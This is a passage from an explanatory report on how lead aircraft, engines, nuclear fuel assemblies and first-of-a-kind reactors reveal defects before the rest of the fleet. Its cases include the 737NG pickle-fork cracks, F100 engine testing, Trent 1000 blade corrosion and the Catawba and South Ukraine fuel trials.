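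Within days of the accident, the FAA ordered inspections of older 737s and limited how high they could fly, to reduce the pressure difference across the skin. Everyone acted on the evidence from the fleet leader only after the aircraft had failed with passengers on board.

### The 737NG "pickle forks"

In September 2019, mechanics converting several 737-800s from passenger aircraft to freighters found cracks in a frame fitting near the wing, called the pickle fork for its shape. The aircraft had made between 35,578 and 37,329 flights. Boeing issued inspection instructions on September 30, and the FAA signed a compulsory order the same day. The agency did not ask for public comments first, because some of the inspections were due before the public could have replied.

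The first order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (October 2019), covered all 737NGs, including 1,911 on the US register. It gave each aircraft a deadline based on how many flights it had made when the order took effect on October 3. The times in the last column of this table assume Qantas's rate of 1,000 flights in seven months.

| Flights made by October 3, 2019 | First inspection due | Approximate time allowed |
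|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | Within seven days | One week |
| 29,500 | By 30,000 flights | Three and a half months |
| 25,000 | Within another 1,000 flights | Seven months |
| 10,000 | By 22,600 flights | Seven years |

Airlines then had to reinspect every aircraft at least every 3,500 flights. If inspectors found a crack, the airline had to repair it before the aircraft could carry passengers again.

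The log-normal model from the fatigue tests shows why this order of inspection makes sense. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical fitting has a visible crack by 55,000 flights and that σ is 0.14. About 8 percent of aircraft would then have a crack at 35,000 flights, 1 percent at 26,000, and less than 1 in 30,000 at 15,000. An inspector is therefore about eight times as likely to find a crack in an aircraft with 35,000 flights as in one with 26,000. Inspecting the youngest aircraft would be almost pointless at this stage, although they will need it later.

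By October 9, airlines had completed 810 inspections and found cracks in 38 aircraft, or 4.7 percent, Boeing told AIN (*Operators Ground 38 Boeing 737NGs for Pickle Fork Cracks*, 2019). Later that month, Boeing said that just over 1,000 aircraft had reached the inspection threshold and that cracks had been found in fewer than 5 percent (The Hill, *Airlines step up checks on Boeing planes after finding cracks*). By then, airlines had inspected every 737NG with more than 30,000 flights and about a third of those with more than 22,600, according to a Boeing filing cited by SBS (*Qantas to step up checks for Boeing 737 cracks*).

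Some aircraft with longer deadlines also had cracks. Qantas had no 737s above 30,000 flights, but it inspected 33 that had made more than 22,600 and found cracks in three, all with about 27,000 flights (Australian Aviation, *Qantas grounds three Boeing 737-800s after cracks found in "pickle fork"*, 2019). Virgin Australia inspected 19 and found none. The two airlines together found cracks in three of 52 aircraft, or 5.8 percent, which is no lower than the worldwide figure.

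These numbers are too small to show that flight count made no difference. Even the difference between the two airlines could be chance. If three cracked aircraft were scattered at random among the 52, all three would be at Qantas about a quarter of the time. American and United, whose 737NGs had all made fewer than 30,000 flights, had also found no cracks by the end of October, though they were still inspecting. But the Australian results suggest that the FAA was right to set a deadline for the second group of aircraft as well as the oldest.

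### How the reports changed the order

The FAA required airlines to report every first inspection to Boeing, including those that found no cracks. The negative reports let Boeing work out how common the cracks were, since it knew that 38 of the 810 inspected aircraft had them. The reports also showed that four aircraft had cracks outside the area inspectors had been told to check, so in November 2019 the FAA expanded that area from two fasteners on each side to eight.

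In the same order, the agency said the findings so far supported its inspection thresholds. Ten months later it proposed changing some of them. Engineers had analyzed more reports and examined cracked fittings in a laboratory, and they concluded that inspections of one version, the 737-900ER, were starting too late and that the repeat interval was too long for every version. The FAA's replacement order, also titled *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021), made the shorter times compulsory in June 2021.

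By then some airlines thought Boeing had enough data. American Airlines and Hainan Airlines asked for 30 days instead of three to send in each report. The FAA allowed 10 because it and Boeing were still using the reports to develop repairs and determine the cause and extent of the cracking. In May 2025, after further reports of cracking, another order under the same title (2025) added ultrasonic inspections, which use sound waves to find cracks inside the metal.

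Looking for cracks was far cheaper than repairing them. The FAA estimated that an inspection took one hour of work and cost $85. The consultancy IBA, quoted by SBS, estimated the cost of repairing one aircraft at $400,000. In the first quarter of 2020, Boeing recorded a $336 million charge for pickle fork repairs (Boeing, 2020).

### Are the passengers part of the test?

A fleet leader carries passengers while it accumulates the wear that gives operators early warning of defects in other aircraft. The passengers haven't agreed to test the aircraft, and most don't know how many flights it has made. This objection became a public dispute in Australia, where union leaders wanted Qantas to ground all its 737s until it had checked them. DW's *Qantas grounds Boeing 737s due to hairline cracks* (2019) reports that the airline called this "completely irresponsible". Chris Snook, Qantas's head of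 engineering, said that a crack did not immediately make an aircraft unsafe. The surrounding structure could share the load, and the cracks the airline found had not reduced the load the structure could carry.

Snook's reply holds if the crack grows slowly, inspectors can find it, and the surrounding structure can carry the load. At Aloha, the inspectors missed the cracks and the straps did not contain the tear. The pickle fork inspections gave airlines more protection because they began long before the end of the fitting's expected life and continued at regular intervals. But engineers had calculated the first repeat interval by standard damage-tolerance methods and it proved too long, so a calculated margin needs to be large enough to allow for errors in the calculation.

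The unions also had a practical point, since the FAA had given Qantas about seven months to inspect its 33 aircraft and Qantas did it in seven days. For a one-hour inspection, a shorter deadline would have been little burden on the airline. But rushing some inspections may be risky, as Aloha's staff missed cracks while working overnight to have the aircraft ready by morning. A regulator could reasonably set shorter deadlines for quick, simple checks and allow more time for long, tedious ones.

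A shorter deadline or a grounding can't protect people who fly before the defect is discovered. The cracked 737s had been carrying passengers until their owners sent them for conversion, so the date of the warning depended partly on the market for used freighters. Passengers on the leading aircraft bear some of the risk of finding out how long the design lasts. Operators can reduce that risk by deliberately inspecting the inside of those aircraft before a conversion or an accident exposes the damage.

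## How are jet engines aged faster than the fleet?

Engineers age a jet engine quickly by running it on the ground through the most damaging parts of its flights and skipping most of the rest. Airframe tests do much the same with gusts and pressurization, but an engine also heats and cools by hundreds of degrees as the pilot moves the throttle. The US Air Force learned how much this matters in the 1970s, when pilots wore out its newest fighter engine by repeatedly changing its power. The Air Force had tested the engine mainly for long hours at high speed.

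### Why throttle movements can matter more than hours

The turbine, which is driven by hot gas from the burning fuel, takes the most damage. When the pilot opens the throttle, the thin edges of a turbine blade heat up and expand before the thicker metal beside them. The cooler metal restrains the edges, creating stress that reverses when the throttle closes. The blade also spins faster at high power, and the outward pull on it grows with the square of its speed. If an engine idles at 60 percent of full speed, going to full throttle nearly triples the pull. *Low-cycle fatigue* is cracking caused by severe loads like these, repeated thousands of times rather than millions.

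Steady running at high power causes a different kind of damage, called creep, in which hot metal under tension slowly stretches. Creep depends on hours, but an hour of gentle cruising adds little creep and almost no fatigue, so total running time is a poor measure of an engine's age.

Pratt & Whitney's F100 powered both the twin-engine F-15 and the single-engine F-16. Its 150-hour qualification test included long periods above Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, to guard against failure from creep. *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*, a history of the engine, compares what the designers planned for with what pilots had done by November 1979:

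| | Design requirement | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Operating life | 3,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Time at full power | 525 hours | 235 hours |
| Time at Mach 1.6 or above | 69 hours | 10 hours |
| Full-throttle cycles | 1,765 | 10,360 (projected over 2,000 hours) |

The F-15's engine was going through almost six times as many throttle cycles as planned in two-thirds of the planned hours, or about nine times as many per hour. The plane could outmaneuver earlier fighters, so its pilots developed new tactics and practiced them with constant changes of power.

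According to the history, it is doubtful that anyone could have predicted so many cycles, but the Air Force should have known they would do damage. An Air Force engineer recalled urging managers to test the engine as they would an airframe, by simulating real missions. Four months after ordering the F100, the Air Force ordered an engine for the B-1 bomber from General Electric (GE), and that contract did include a durability requirement based on damage from thermal cycles.

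Testing with the right number of throttle cycles might still have missed some weaknesses. Overheating caused three-quarters of the F100's first 54 turbine failures. In 13 cases the overheating began when airflow through the engine broke down, and another 15 failures came from hot spots caused by uneven fuel burning. A test engine that ran smoothly might have had neither problem.

### Accelerated mission testing

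To design an accelerated mission test, engineers record how pilots use the engine, including throttle positions, temperatures and time at each power setting. They shorten the flights by removing most of the steady cruising but keeping the starts, stops, throttle movements and hot running. Each throttle movement must still last long enough for the metal to heat through, because a thick turbine disk takes longer to warm than a thin blade. Finally, they compare parts from the test engine with parts from engines in service to check that the damage looks similar.

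The numbers in this example are invented. A fighter's two-hour flight has 20 minutes at idle, 75 minutes of cruising and 25 minutes at full power. The engine starts and stops once, and the throttle swings from idle to full power and back eight times. If each swing does a quarter as much fatigue damage to the turbine disk as a start and stop, the flight does as much damage as 1 + 8 × ¼ = 3 starts and stops.

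The engineers cut cruising to five minutes and keep everything else, so the test version of the flight takes 50 minutes. In 1,000 hours, the test engine completes 1,200 of these flights, which represent 2,400 flight hours and 3,600 units of fatigue damage. It also spends 500 hours at full power, the same as in 1,200 real flights.

Engineers need a separate conversion from test hours to flight hours for each kind of damage. If they also cut the full-power running to 10 minutes per simulated flight, the same 1,000 hours would cover about 1,700 flights, or 3,400 flight hours of fatigue. But the engine would spend only 286 hours at full power, as much as it would in 1,400 flight hours, so the test would be too easy on any part that fails by creep.

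A real test of the B-1's F101 engine achieved a similar speed-up. In 11 months, an Air Force test center in Tennessee ran the engine for 2,145 hours through 1,504 missions, the equivalent of about 4,700 flight hours, or about 10 years of service (Ortiz, 2014, *AEDC completes longest engine test in its history*). Leaving out running that causes no damage therefore made each test hour equivalent to about 2.2 flight hours. The rest of the gain came from running the engine about five times as many hours a year as a bomber would.

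Some missions in the F101 test also needed hot summer air, but the Tennessee summer of 2014 was too mild, so the center had to heat the air itself. Other tests focus on different kinds of damage. FlightGlobal describes one in which an F100 lit its afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust, more than 14,000 times in 4,565 simulated cycles.

The Air Force also uses these tests to decide how long engines can stay in service between overhauls. *AEDC's accelerated mission test provides savings for the U.S. Air Force* (Ortiz, 2014) reports that a 15-month test of another F100 version supported an increase from 4,000 to 5,000 cycles, or from eight years to ten. Running an engine past its current limit also gives weak parts more chance to fail on the ground.

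Some low-cycle fatigue problems still reach the fleet despite accelerated testing. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that fatigue in turbine blades of the F-22 fighter's F119 engines had led to seven class A mishaps, the military's most serious category, and nearly $23 million in damage. The Air Force and Pratt & Whitney then spent $21 million retrofitting the whole fleet. Accelerated testing can miss a fatigue defect if the simulated missions are too gentle, or if only some production lots have the defect.

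### Engines that lead the fleet in flight

An air force can also fly a few engines harder than the rest and take them apart at set intervals. Repeated teardowns of these *lead-the-fleet engines* show how fast damage is growing but, like other fleet leaders, the engines gain their lead slowly. If most engines fly 250 hours a year and the lead engines fly 500, the lead engines need four years to reach 2,000 hours. An engine run on the ground at the pace of the F101 test could accumulate the same wear in about five months.

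The Air Force ran accelerated tests on an F100 engine called the Super Pacer at simulated altitudes of up to 50,000 feet. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the engine had completed 5,000 cycles by 1992 to test a modified turbine blade. In 1996 it went through more accelerated tests to determine how the F100 would age.

The clearest warning from F100s in flight came from the F-15, which entered service before the F-16. F-15 pilots found that the engine's compressor could stall and fail to recover, a fault called stall stagnation. They then had to shut the engine down and restart it. By early 1979 the fault had forced 50 single-engine landings. The F-15 was a relatively safe aircraft in which to discover it because it had a second engine, whereas an F-16 pilot who couldn't restart would have to glide to a landing or eject.

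Engineers reduced the stall rate from 9 per 1,000 engine flying hours in early 1976 to 4.1 by the end of 1977, and the F-16 had relatively few stagnations. *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* credits the early discovery in the F-15. However, the F-16 also had an extra part to keep disturbances out of the engine's core and a different air inlet, which the Secretary of the Air Force considered a reason for its better record. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the early discovery.

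Inspections of engines in service also caught turbine damage. In 1979 mechanics began looking inside F100s with a borescope, a flexible fiber-optic viewing tube, without removing the engines from the aircraft. In one urgent check, they rejected 23 percent of the 557 engines. Turbine failures then fell sharply, and the Air Force was able to extend the interval between major teardowns from 900 cycles to 1,350.

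### The 3,000-cycle test for long flights over water

A twin-engine airliner crossing an ocean may have to fly for hours on one engine if the other fails, so regulators traditionally wanted a long service record before allowing such flights. Federal Register (2003) gives the normal US requirement as at least 250,000 engine hours in the world fleet for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. A new engine has no such record, and an airline that buys it for ocean routes doesn't want to spend years building one over land.

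The Federal Register's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) introduced an alternative for early approval. Under 14 CFR 33.201, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 33.201*, the manufacturer must run an engine through at least 3,000 start-stop cycles that represent complete flights, from take-off thrust to landing. It must also simulate three diversions, each at maximum continuous power for the longest diversion time it wants approved, which totals nine hours for a three-hour limit.

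An airliner making two long flights a day would take about four years to complete 3,000 cycles, so the test is a good way to look for fatigue before airlines encounter it. The test is much less likely to reveal random failures. Suppose a fuel control fails about once in 50,000 hours, whatever its age. Airlines would expect about five failures in 250,000 hours. If each test cycle takes an hour, the 3,000-cycle test has only about a 6 percent chance of producing one. This helps explain why the manufacturer's experience also counts under the rule. A company without enough service data must show equivalent knowledge of design practices that prevent known problems.

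### Corrosion in the Trent 1000

Like an airframe rig test, an accelerated engine test doesn't reproduce years of corrosion. The F101 went through ten years' worth of cycles in Tennessee in 11 months, so it had only 11 months to corrode.

In December 2017, two Air New Zealand Boeing 787s had to return to Auckland on consecutive days after each had a turbine blade break off in a Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engine. Corrosion had started cracks in the part of the blade that fits into the turbine disk. New Zealand's accident investigator, TAIC, reported in *Interim report AO-2017-009* (2018) that the engines had completed 1,545 and 1,453 cycles. That is about half the 3,000 cycles in the US early-approval test, so even passing that test in clean air would have given little protection.

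Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 durability* attributes some of the engine's early wear to air pollution over particular airports. The blades were damaged by sulphidation, a reaction between contaminants and air at high temperatures. An engine's route can therefore affect its wear more than its age does.

Six blades had already broken off in flight on other Trent 1000s, and Rolls-Royce was replacing the blades with ones that had a different alloy and a better coating. Because it couldn't modify every engine at once, it used a model to predict how fast cracks would grow in each engine's blades, then set a removal date for each engine with some margin. Both Air New Zealand engines failed before their removal dates, one with 192 cycles left.

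Rolls-Royce could adjust the model for each airline's conditions, but it had not done so for Air New Zealand because it had examined too few of the airline's blades. After the failures, it shortened the limit for that airline's engines by 400 cycles and made similar reductions for other airlines on which it had little data. According to TAIC, a reduction of that size would have removed both engines from service before they failed. When engineers know little about local conditions, starting with a shorter limit is safer than using one based on the fleet average.

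The corrosion also threatened the main protection of a twin-engine aircraft, the low chance that both engines will fail on one flight. Two engines that have flown the same routes for the same time may have similar cracks, and if one shuts down, the other has to work harder. European regulators ordered airlines not to pair certain engines with high cycle counts on the same aircraft. According to The Engineer, unscheduled 787 groundings cost Rolls-Royce about £450 million in a single year.

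### Testing with dust

Manufacturers can add some of the missing environmental conditions to the test. To test engines that will fly over deserts, GE blows dust into them on the ground, matching the amount, speed and path of the particles to a typical flight over the Arabian Desert. Noon (2025) explains in a company article, *GE Aerospace Is Committed to Raising the Bar on Engine Durability*, that GE runs some engines for thousands of cycles with dust, some without, and others with improved parts. This lets engineers separate the effect of dust from ordinary wear and measure how much a new part helps.

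These tests help much more when they are done before an engine enters service. GE and its French partner Safran had already delivered many LEAP engines, which power the Airbus A320neo and Boeing 737 MAX families, before dust testing helped them design tougher parts. GE Aerospace (2026) told investors that the two companies had upgraded just over 30 percent of the LEAP engines on the Airbus aircraft by April 2026. The GE9X, designed for Boeing's new 777X, had completed 1,600 dust cycles by November 2025, before any airline had flown it. But engineers still learn which dust to use, and how much, partly from engines already flying in the region.

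### The GE9X seal

In January 2026, GE identified a durability problem with a GE9X seal that connects the front and rear sections of the engine. Larry Culp, GE's chief executive, said staff had found a crack while an engine from the 777X flight-test program was in the shop. He described the crack as "something we've seen before" but did not say in which engine. US regulators had certified the GE9X in September 2020, and by late 2025 the test program had completed more than 30,000 cycles.

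The lead engine revealed the seal problem before any airline was carrying passengers with the GE9X. GE redesigned the seal and began shipping engines with the new version in the third quarter of 2026, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*. In September the new part still needed regulators' approval. The Spokesman-Review (2026) reported that engines with the old seal may need a retrofit during later overhauls.

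The effect on the 777X's schedule is less clear. In September, GE's chief financial officer said the seal would not delay entry into service in 2027. The same month, *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, an article on the German site airliners.de, reported that Boeing's chief executive had announced further delays because the GE9X was awaiting approval.

Boeing's earlier delays had also increased the lead margin. The 777X was already six years behind schedule when the seal problem became public. If Boeing had delivered it on time, airlines would have been flying the engine for several years by then, and one of their engines might have developed the crack first.

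## How is a new nuclear fuel tried in a few assemblies first?

Utilities try a new nuclear fuel by loading a few assemblies of it, called lead test assemblies, into a working reactor. They inspect the assemblies whenever the reactor refuels and send some of the rods to a laboratory. The assemblies age no faster than the fuel around them, whereas an engine on a test stand can go through ten years of wear in one year. A trial often takes four to six years, and developing a fuel from first experiments to routine use can take well over a decade.

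The fuel in most power reactors is uranium dioxide, in ceramic pellets about a third of an inch wide. Manufacturers stack the pellets in thin metal tubes, usually made of a zirconium alloy. These tubes, called *cladding*, keep radioactive material out of the cooling water. A filled tube is a fuel rod, and an assembly is a bundle of rods held in place by metal grids. Vogtle 2, a reactor in Georgia, holds 193 assemblies of 264 rods each, or nearly 51,000 rods. About every 18 months its operator, Southern Nuclear, shuts it down to replace nearly half the assemblies and rearrange the rest. (These figures come from *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Fuels, Materials, and Structures Subcommittee* (2023), the transcript of a meeting of outside experts who advise the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC.) The period between shutdowns is a *refueling cycle*. Engineers measure how far fuel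 has aged mainly by *burnup*, the energy each ton has produced.

### From small samples to full batches

Engineers usually start by testing small samples in a research reactor to check that the pellets and cladding don't damage each other. These tests can't show how a 13-foot rod behaves in a bundle, so engineers then load lead rods or assemblies in a power reactor. *Accident Tolerant Fuel Lead Test Assemblies*, Clifford's presentation for the NRC, gives three reasons for doing so: to demonstrate how the fuel performs, to take measurements in the plant's storage pool, and to supply used material for laboratory work.

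AREVA's *Poolside Postirradiation Examination of MOX Lead Assemblies* (2009) describes the inspections of four assemblies at Catawba 1 in South Carolina, done in a pool whose water shielded the technicians from radiation. After the first refueling cycle, technicians filmed every face of each assembly, measured its length with a gauge rod, and checked how much the assemblies had bowed and the rods had grown. After the second, they also measured corrosion, the spacing between rods, and the stiffness of the springs at the top. A camera can film only the outer rods, which are 64 of the 264 in this design. AREVA found so little corrosion on the outer rods that it did not measure the inner ones.

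Some tests require a *hot cell*, a heavily shielded room where technicians cut up radioactive rods by remote control. This step can add years. Lead test rods from Global Nuclear Fuel, a General Electric venture, finished their first refueling cycle at the Hatch plant in Georgia in February 2020. The rods left for Oak Ridge National Laboratory that November, according to Nuclear News' *ORNL to examine irradiated accident tolerant fuel assemblies* (2020). Oak Ridge was still testing metal from Hatch in fiscal year 2023.

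The manufacturer then uses the results to seek NRC approval for the fuel and for the computer models that predict its behavior. Plants that want to load full batches may also need license amendments. The process can be quick for a modest change. Westinghouse's ADOPT pellets, which contain small amounts of chromium and aluminum oxides, went into the Byron plant in Illinois in 2019, and the NRC issued its safety evaluation in June 2022, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

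New cladding takes longer. The US Department of Energy started its program for accident-tolerant fuels in 2012 and aimed to bring them to market by 2025 (World Nuclear News' *Accident tolerant fuel completes full operating lifecycle*). By 2025 it was aiming for widespread adoption by 2030.

A utility can load a full batch before the trial ends. If it does so after the lead assemblies have completed two refueling cycles, the lead margin is two cycles for as long as those assemblies stay in the reactor. If the utility removes them, the batch catches up with them in about three years.

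### Where in the core to put them

Standard US license wording allows "a limited number" of lead test assemblies in "nonlimiting core regions" before their testing is complete. The NRC's *Clarification of Regulatory Path for Lead Test Assemblies* (2019) explains both conditions. A position is nonlimiting if the new fuel stays further from its thermal and mechanical limits than the surrounding fuel does from its own, both in normal operation and in the accidents that the plant's safety analysis covers. The permissible number of assemblies has no fixed maximum and can grow as data accumulate. Past trials ranged from a few rods in one assembly to eight assemblies, while US reactors hold between 121 and 800.

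If a trial meets both conditions, the utility may be able to proceed without asking the NRC first. It makes its own evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59, a rule on changes and experiments at nuclear plants, and NRC inspectors check a sample of these evaluations. The utility needs a license amendment if the trial would

- break either condition of the license wording;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions;
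- exceed a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material; or
- require unapproved methods for calculating the core's operating limits.

The utility may still use unapproved methods to evaluate the lead assemblies, because approved ones may not yet exist for a new material. David Lochbaum and Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected to the 2018 draft of the NRC's letter. They argued that a letter was the wrong way to communicate expectations about safety rules, and that this one was unnecessary given the existing rule, properly applied, and a pending change to another rule. The NRC issued the letter anyway. Since the utility is judging its own trial with incomplete data, safety depends heavily on using only a few assemblies and placing them where conditions in the core are mild.

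But a lead assembly in a milder position is also tested less severely. Suppose it runs at 90 percent of the power of the hottest assembly in a later full batch. In the time the lead assembly takes to reach a burnup of 45 gigawatt-days per ton, the hottest one would reach 50. The trial would not have covered those last 5 gigawatt-days per ton, or the higher power at which the hottest assembly ran throughout. A utility can keep four assemblies out of the hottest positions, but when most of the core is the new fuel, some of it has to go there.

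AREVA compromised at Catawba by using high-power but nonlimiting positions that it expected to represent those in a full batch. Southern Nuclear went further at Vogtle 2, where it obtained a license amendment in 2023 for four assemblies that could occupy limiting positions for two refueling cycles. Each contains four rods with uranium enriched to as much as 6 percent, above the usual US ceiling of 5 percent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, so these rods would be among the hottest in the core for part of the time.

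Ryan Joyce, Southern Nuclear's licensing manager, told the NRC's advisers that the position was a by-product of the enrichment, but agreed that running the assemblies harder would give more useful data for full batches. Adviser José March-Leuba called the plan "very daring", because engineers use lead assemblies when they don't yet have enough data to be confident in the fuel. Joyce replied that the company's analysis gave it fairly high confidence that the assemblies would work. Only 16 of the core's 51,000 rods had the higher enrichment, and they had to meet the same operating limits as the other fuel. Southern Nuclear also kept the assemblies away from control rods, because power surges around a control rod if an accident ejects it.

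Running a test assembly in a reactor, even in the hottest permitted position, can't show how the fuel behaves when cooling fails. The main advantage claimed for accident-tolerant fuel is how it behaves in that situation, and the evidence for this has to come from laboratory tests on samples.

### Trials of accident-tolerant fuel

Ordinary zirconium cladding reacts with steam when it overheats, producing hydrogen. Manufacturers have tried to slow this reaction by coating the cladding or replacing the zirconium alloy. They have also changed the pellets.

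| Reactor and loading date | New fuel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch 1, early 2018 | Coated rods, and empty tubes of an iron-chromium-aluminum alloy | Irradiated alloy was brittle at room temperature |
| Vogtle 2, April 2019 | 16 chromium-coated rods in four assemblies, with modified pellets in every rod | Completed three refueling cycles; Framatome reported expected results |
| Byron 2, from 2019 | Coated rods, ADOPT pellets and uranium silicide pellets | Coated rods and ADOPT pellets had run for two refueling cycles by 2023 |
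| Calvert Cliffs 2, 2021 | One assembly with 176 coated rods | Returned to the core after inspections in 2023 and 2025 |
| Vogtle 2, spring 2025 | Four assemblies with 16 rods enriched to as much as 6 percent | First inspection due in about fall 2026 |

The most informative result came from the hot cells at Oak Ridge. Samples of IronClad, GE's iron-chromium-aluminum alloy, broke at room temperature without first stretching permanently, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Examinations of BWR Lead Test Rods*. At reactor temperature, some samples stretched by up to 3 percent. *Post irradiation examinations of FeCrAl cladding in PWR condition* (2024) reports that irradiated cladding from the same family of alloys was brittle at 50°C and below, whereas new cladding stayed ductile even at 25°C. Brittleness at low temperatures matters because cladding also has to survive handling, storage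 and transport after it leaves the reactor. A camera in the pool could not have revealed this brittleness. The first IronClad tubes at Hatch contained no fuel, so a break in one would not have released any.

The Hatch rods also included the first version of ARMOR, GE's coating for zirconium cladding. By 2022 GE was working on two later versions, and Idaho National Laboratory's *AFC Accomplishments* (2022) describes their screening test results as mixed. The first version's years in the reactor are only indirect evidence about a coating with a different structure.

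Framatome tested its chromium coating more gradually. The 16 coated rods at Vogtle could show how the coating held up, but each sat in a bundle of mostly uncoated rods. The company therefore loaded a full assembly of coated rods at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, partly to see how the rods interacted with the rest of the assembly. After the first refueling cycle of one lead assembly with Framatome's coated rods, inspectors found very little corrosion and no unexpected growth (Idaho National Laboratory). The Calvert Cliffs assembly is due to finish its third refueling cycle in spring 2027 and then go to a government laboratory, according to World Nuclear News' *Accident-tolerant fuel completes second US PWR cycle*. That leaves about three years for laboratory work and approval before the 2030 target.

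The Westinghouse assemblies at Vogtle 2 were the first in a US commercial reactor to be enriched above 5 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Testing Starts on First Higher Enriched Fuel in U.S. Commercial Reactor* (2025). They also combine coated cladding with ADOPT pellets in about half the rods. If one of these assemblies has a problem, engineers may need to compare several kinds of rod to find the cause. By May 2026, before the first inspection was due, the NRC had received slides on a proposed amendment to allow a third refueling cycle (*Vogtle, Units 1 and 2* (2026)). Joyce had said in 2023 that a third cycle would probably exceed the existing burnup limit.

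### A fault that lead assemblies exposed

The four assemblies at Catawba 1 contained mixed-oxide fuel, made partly with plutonium from dismantled nuclear weapons. The trial went beyond the reactor's approved analyses, so its operator, Duke Energy, needed a license amendment. The assemblies went into service in June 2005.

Neutrons make the metal tubes that run the length of an assembly lengthen, so designers leave a gap above the assembly for this growth. If the growth filled the gap, the assembly would press against the plates that hold the core in place and could be damaged. AREVA allowed the assemblies to use half the gap in the first refueling cycle, and all four stayed within that limit. After the second cycle, which ended in May 2008, three of the four had grown beyond the limit for returning to the reactor. They passed every other check, but Duke did not load them for the third cycle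 it had planned.

Friends of the Earth's *Nuclear fuel test failure raises concerns* (2008) said Duke had aborted the trial after three years instead of four and a half, and called the growth a safety hazard. AREVA's spokesman told World Nuclear News, in *Areva*, that the growth was "extremely slight" and that the acceptance limit was separate from the safety limits. He also said the trial was complete, and AREVA's qualification plan supports this because it made the third refueling cycle optional. But the assemblies had grown more than their designers had allowed for. An inspection after one refueling cycle would have missed the excess growth. Full batches would probably have had the same problem, because it affected three of the four lead assemblies and came from ordinary exposure to neutrons.

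### A fault that appeared only in full batches

In 2005 the South Ukraine plant loaded six Westinghouse lead assemblies among Russian-made fuel in unit 3. The assemblies had completed four refueling cycles by 2010, and inspectors found nothing wrong. Hoglund, Riznychenko and colleagues concluded in *Performance of the Westinghouse WWER-1000 fuel design* (2011) that the design was fully compatible with the other fuel.

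By then the plant was already loading full batches of a different version. Nuclear Engineering International, whose account closely follows Westinghouse's view, says the company had stiffened the assembly and changed the material in 13 of its 16 grids to one that absorbs fewer neutrons. It had also moved production from South Carolina to Sweden. The plant loaded 42 of the new assemblies in unit 3 in early 2010, then 42 more in each of units 2 and 3 in 2011.

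During refueling in 2012, workers found scratches on several assemblies and damage to some of the grids. The assemblies in this type of reactor are hexagonal and fit closely together, and many of the Russian ones had bent. When cranes moved the Westinghouse assemblies in and out, the assemblies caught on their neighbors, and the sideways force exceeded the strength of the grids. Abdullayev, Kulish and colleagues found in *Westinghouse Fuel Assemblies Performance after Operation in South-Ukraine NPP Mixed Core* (2013) that the Russian assemblies, which were stiffer, largely determined how the Westinghouse ones bent. No rods leaked, but Ukraine's regulator refused to allow any more new assemblies of that version.

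The change in grid material is one likely reason the lead assemblies did not reveal the problem. The damaged grids had outer straps of a zirconium alloy, and Westinghouse's replacement had thicker straps of a stronger nickel alloy. The small number of lead assemblies may also have mattered. If workers lower each assembly into the core once per refueling cycle, they loaded the six lead assemblies about 24 times in all and the full batches nearly 300 times by the end of the 2012 refueling. The full batches therefore had about 12 times as many chances to catch on a bent neighboring assembly.

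Growth at Catawba depended on exposure, so a few assemblies could reveal it once they had been in the core long enough. More years in the reactor might not have revealed the weakness at South Ukraine, because the six assemblies did not have the altered grids. Westinghouse needed to test those grids against the sideways forces of loading, which it could do without a reactor. After 2012 it put a stronger version through extensive mechanical tests, and the plant changed its loading order. The first batch of the stronger version went into unit 3 without damage in March 2015.

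## What did the first AP1000 and EPR reactors reveal to those that followed?

The first AP1000 and EPR reactors revealed vibrating pipes, overheated insulation and leaking fuel. Builders could usually correct these faults in later plants before startup, but seldom before construction. The American company Westinghouse designed the AP1000, and French and German companies designed the EPR. Both are large reactors in which pumps drive hot, pressurized water through the core to steam generators.

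In a lead plant, the pipes, pumps and procedures are all new at once, whereas new fuel is tried in a plant where these are already familiar. Water at full flow can shake a pipe that was still when the plant was cold. Heat can build up where engineers expected insulation to stop it, and following a written procedure can switch off the wrong equipment. Many such faults appear during *hot functional testing*, when staff bring the plant to operating temperature and pressure before loading fuel. Others appear during startup testing, when staff raise the reactor's power in steps.

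### The order of construction and startup

The first plant of a design to start construction may not be the first to operate. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 was the first EPR to start construction, in 2005, but China's Taishan 1 was the first to enter commercial operation, according to NucNet's *China EPR goes offline for maintenance and to replace damaged fuel* (2021).

| Reactor | Construction began | Commercial operation |
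|---|---|---|
| **AP1000** | | |
| Sanmen 1, China | April 2009 | September 2018 |
| Haiyang 1, China | September 2009 | October 2018 |
| Sanmen 2, China | December 2009 | November 2018 |
| Haiyang 2, China | June 2010 | 2019 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | 2013 | July 2023 |
| Vogtle 4, United States | 2013 | 2024 |
| **EPR** | | |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005 | 2023 |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | Joined the grid in December 2024 |
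| Taishan 1, China | 2009 | December 2018 |
| Taishan 2, China | 2010 | 2019 |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain | 2018 | Still under construction |

Sanmen 1 started construction five months before Haiyang 1 and eight months before Sanmen 2, but it entered commercial operation only 31 days before Haiyang 1 and 45 days before Sanmen 2. The builders had nearly finished the second and third units before the first had run, which is the same concurrency seen with the F-35. Vogtle 3's builders had much more warning, almost five years, but that unit too was under construction for most of the time that Sanmen 1 was in testing.

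### The AP1000's coolant pumps

Each AP1000 has four reactor coolant pumps, which are almost seven meters tall and weigh about 91 tonnes each. The motor is sealed inside the pump, which removes the risk of a leaking shaft seal. Nobody had built a pump of this kind so large before, according to MDEP's *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt with AP1000 Reactor Coolant Pumps* (2018). (MDEP, the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, is a group of nuclear regulators that share their reviews of new designs.)

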